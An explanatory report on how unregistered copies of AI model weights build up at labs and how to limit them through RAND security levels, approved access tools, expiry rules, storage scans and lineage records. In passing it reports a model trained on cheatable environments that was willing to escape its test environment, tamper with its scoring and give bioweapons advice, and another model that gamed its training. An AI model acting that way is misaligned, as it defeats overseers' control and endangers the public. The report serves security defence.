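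RAND points out that a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy, however well the other copies are protected.

### How copies accumulate

Suppose a team needs results from a trillion-parameter model by Friday. On Monday an engineer copies the 2 TB checkpoint to storage near the team's machines so that jobs will start faster. One test needs a different file format, which adds 2 TB. A 4-bit version for quick experiments adds 0.5 TB, averaging the weights with those of an older checkpoint adds 2 TB, and a finished job leaves a 2 TB copy in a cache. By Friday the lab has five more sets of weights, totalling 8.5 TB, and the register still lists only the two original checkpoints.

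| Item | How it arises | What makes it sensitive | Would a register of official checkpoints include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged checkpoint | A team copies a model before a deadline | It is a complete model | Only the original |
| Debugging dump | A program saves its memory when it crashes | It may contain weights and the text the model was processing | No |
| Converted or compressed version | A tool needs another format or fewer bits | It is a usable model, sometimes a quarter of the size | Only if the conversion tool registers it |
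| Merged model | A researcher averages checkpoints | It may be the lab's best model | Only if a merge service made it |
| Leftover cache | A job stores weights locally and doesn't delete them | It may be a complete model | No |
| Exception never withdrawn | A temporary permission outlasts its purpose | People or programs can go on making copies | No, because it is a permission |

How much a debugging dump reveals depends on what the program had in memory. If 64 machines share a complete 14 TB training state evenly, each holds about 219 GB, including 31 GB of 16-bit weights. A dump from one machine contains only a small part of the model. But if a fault stops all 64 and each saves its memory, the dumps together contain everything a thief would need to continue the training run.

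A derived model can also be more dangerous than its parent. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating, to study how cheating would affect it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in simulations this model was willing to break out of its test environment, tamper with its own scoring and give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. If someone kept an unlabelled copy of such a model, a colleague could mistake it for an ordinary checkpoint.

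Old exceptions are easy to overlook because nothing stops working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes one that lasted 11 months, until April 2026, in which traffic from the vendors who supply human feedback ran without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The unfiltered traffic involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. An "internal use" flag caused the exception, according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary that quotes the company's document at length. The same flag switched off logging of the filters' warnings. This exception exposed no weights, but a permission to read weights could outlast its purpose in the same way.

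### What is known about labs

No lab appears to have published a count of its unregistered copies. The best evidence that they are common is RAND's allowance for them at its second security level, SL2. A lab at SL2 may have several untracked copies on its internal network, for example because researchers copied the weights to a separate server to use them. Each copy must still be on a server with access controls and encryption, never on a laptop. The lab must either prevent copies that break these rules or search for them regularly.

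At SL3, RAND no longer lets researchers make an extra copy on their own. The lab keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, such as one each for training, research and production. It sets the number of copies in advance and records each new one. The main reason is that SL3, unlike SL2, has to withstand insiders. A lab moving from SL2 to SL3 therefore has to find the copies it let people make without telling anyone.

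Accidents can expose files this large. RAND cites a 2023 case in which AI researchers at Microsoft exposed 38 TB of confidential data, the size of 19 copies of a trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter.

Anthropic's public documents don't make clear how many copies of its model weights exist. The company's February 2026 risk report includes an inventory, but it covers only models that Anthropic serves to customers or staff, and it groups them into categories. A checkpoint that nobody is running would not be in it. Anthropic may have a more detailed register that it doesn't publish.

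*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that monitoring of AI use still didn't cover all employees, or all activity on clusters with very sensitive resources. It reports that one monitor checked 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models used tools. These monitors look for harmful behaviour in records of what a model did. They can't replace an inventory of storage, since a person can leave a copy behind without using an AI model.

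By the end of August, Anthropic had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. In a company-wide effort begun in April, it had also reduced how many human and automated accounts have standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and retired old infrastructure configurations. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work. Cutting accounts should reduce the number of new unregistered copies, but the company doesn't report whether it found any existing ones.

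### Why employees work around controls

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended heavily on how much compliance burdened them and what they gained from it. People complied up to a point, then complied less. Beautement and colleagues argue that an organisation should treat this willingness as a limited budget and use it where compliance matters most.

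Suppose a researcher will put up with five hours of security chores a month. Anthropic requires users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. If each login takes 30 seconds, eight a day add up to 80 minutes over 20 working days. That leaves 220 minutes for requests to the broker, enough for seven that take half an hour each or 44 that take five minutes. A lab might therefore get fewer shadow copies by making an unrelated control less tedious.

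A lab can't estimate the size of the budget from the interviews, and 17 people is a small sample. But the basic trade-off should apply to researchers, who bear the delay themselves while preventing a theft mostly benefits the company and the public.

Threatening researchers with punishment may hide the problem, because they would be less likely to report a forgotten checkpoint. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, criticise organisations that prescribe behaviour and punish anyone who departs from it. RAND wants employees to be able to report a lost device easily and without blame, and a lab could treat forgotten copies the same way. Training also has limits. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (Bentham's Gaze, 2020) starts from the observation that employees may not adopt the behaviour that policy recommends.

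Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse described a more careful kind of workaround in *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), based on 118 interviews at a large multinational company. Some employees who cared about security but thought they couldn't follow the official rules had made up their own, usually without security staff knowing. The paper recommends learning from these workarounds instead of trying to eliminate them.

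This is probably the closest match to an AI lab. A team might keep a copy of a checkpoint on a restricted server, encrypt it and agree to delete it after the project. That is better than leaving it in an open folder, but the security team can't monitor or delete a copy it doesn't know about.

Koppel, Smith and colleagues studied hospitals in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015). They interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, shadowed clinicians, and spoke to 19 security and computing specialists. They found dozens of ways staff bypassed access rules, generally because the rules got in the way of treating patients.

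Few researchers at an AI lab face that kind of pressure, though an engineer trying to rescue a failing training run may come close. The hospital study is also mainly about access to computers, so it is better evidence about motives than about how often people would copy a model. Unlike most clinicians, researchers can write a program that repeats a workaround for the whole team, and AI agents could repeat it even faster. If one step in 1,000 left behind a 2 TB copy, the 100 agents in the earlier example would add about 29 TB of unregistered models every day.

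### A faster approved route

The most direct remedy is to make the broker easier to use than a private copy. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans that included "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights". For work that still needed the weights, it planned to grant temporary access if an employee gave a reason and another employee approved.

This can reduce shadow copies only if the tools cover the tasks that lead researchers to make them. A researcher who needs a 4-bit model should be able to request one and receive a reference to it, while the service makes the file, registers it and keeps it inside the service. The service could also keep one shared cache near the machines, so that each team doesn't make its own copy.

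If approvals are very quick, people may stop reading the requests. Anthropic noticed this with a different kind of approval, in which employees usually review certain commands before a coding agent runs them. This review appeared weak against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. The company thought this was probably because reviewers almost never find anything malicious and so become less careful. Automatically approving a few well-understood operations, and having people review the rest, would leave reviewers more time for unusual requests.

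### Copies that expire

An expiry date limits the number of copies even if people go on making them at the same rate. If a lab makes $c$ copies a week and each lasts $L$ weeks on average, then in the long run the number that exist at any time is

$$N = cL$$

A lab that makes 50 new copies a week and deletes each after one week has about 50 at any time. If copies last 26 weeks on average, it has 1,300, which take up 2.6 petabytes at 2 TB each. Some copies can last much longer than average. If people forget one copy in 20 and nobody ever deletes it, the lab gains 130 permanent copies each year.

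RAND's SL3 rules require people to renew their permissions periodically, but ending someone's permission doesn't delete any copies they made while they had it. Backups can also preserve a model after the lab deletes the original file.

Automatic deletion suits caches and test merges much better than training checkpoints. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview and resumed from an earlier checkpoint because the model had begun to game its training. A rule that deleted every checkpoint after two days would have deleted the one Anthropic needed. For training checkpoints, the service could prompt the owner before deleting anything and move unclaimed files into central storage.

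### Searching storage

Regular searches can find copies that people have forgotten. A search program can look for very large files and for the formats, table names and shapes that language models use. Many of the files it flags will be harmless. Suppose storage holds a million large files, of which 1,000 are unregistered copies of protected models. If a search finds 95% of the copies and wrongly flags 1% of the other files, it produces 950 correct results and 9,990 false alarms.

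A second check can compare the numbers in a flagged file with those in registered models, after the program puts both models in the same layout. For two unrelated models, the correlation between 10,000 weights at matching positions would usually be within about 0.02 of zero. For a model and its 4-bit version, it would be about 0.99 if the weights are roughly normally distributed. Two fine-tunes of one base model would also be highly correlated, so the check can identify a model's family more reliably than its exact version.

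People still have to act on the results. When Anthropic ran automatic checks on its reinforcement learning environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The same could easily happen with thousands of flagged files.

The search program has to read every storage location and the registered models, so an attacker who took over its account would gain more access than any researcher has. The program should run inside the protected environment and return only file locations and match scores.

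A lab can estimate how many copies it is missing by searching in two independent ways, such as a storage scan and a request for teams to report what they have. If the two methods find $n_1$ and $n_2$ copies, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If the scan finds 60 copies, the teams report 50, and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100. The lab has found 80 of them, so about 20 are still missing. The true number may be higher, because teams are likely to have forgotten the same dumps and old caches that the scan doesn't recognise.

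These methods are meant for accidental copies. Anthropic planned to detect intruders with decoys, including fake model weights, that trigger an alert when someone opens them. A decoy may reveal someone looking for models to steal, but it doesn't help find a real model that someone has forgotten.

### Lineage records

A merge service can record each new model's parents, owner and expiry date. A lineage record does the same for every kind of derived model and adds the model's purpose. Suppose a lab makes three fine-tunes of a checkpoint, then makes one compressed version and two merges from each fine-tune, giving the checkpoint 12 descendants. If the lab later finds a backdoor in the checkpoint, staff can use the record to find and test all 12. They can also raise the protection level of all 12 if tests show that the checkpoint was more dangerous than they thought.

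Recording why a model was made is as important as recording which model it was derived from. The record for the model that Anthropic trained to cheat should warn people not to use it as a normal assistant or as a starting point for another model, since they couldn't tell this from the file's size or format.

Recording a model's lineage is easy when a service creates the model, but reconstructing it afterwards is much harder. Older copies can also escape a labelling system, as happened with Anthropic's training data. Anthropic wanted to exclude a set of transcripts of misbehaving models, and the original files carried markers for filters to detect. But people had copied the files before the markers were added, according to the August report quoted by thezvi. The filters were also misconfigured, and nobody noticed for several model generations. A lab that introduces lineage records therefore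 has to search for models that predate them and regularly test that the system still catches an unlabelled model.

### Counting workarounds

Unregistered copies can also show what the broker lacks. Suppose a lab finds 80 in three months and asks the owners why they made them. If 36 were format conversions, 20 were caches, 14 were test merges and 10 were for debugging, a conversion function would address the largest group. After adding one, the lab should check whether conversions outside the broker fall. If they don't, the function may be too slow or may not support the formats people need.

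The count is useful only if people answer honestly. If managers reward teams for having few unregistered copies, the number of reports may fall while the number of copies stays the same. A lab can guard against this by comparing reports with storage searches and by letting owners register forgotten copies without penalty.

Instead of copying the weights, a researcher who needs a function the broker lacks may switch to a small open model or drop the project, as some academics did when commercial interfaces were too restrictive. The broker should also record the requests it refused and those that researchers abandoned while waiting for approval. These records still won't include researchers who never asked because they knew they would be refused, so someone has to talk to the teams that hardly use the broker.
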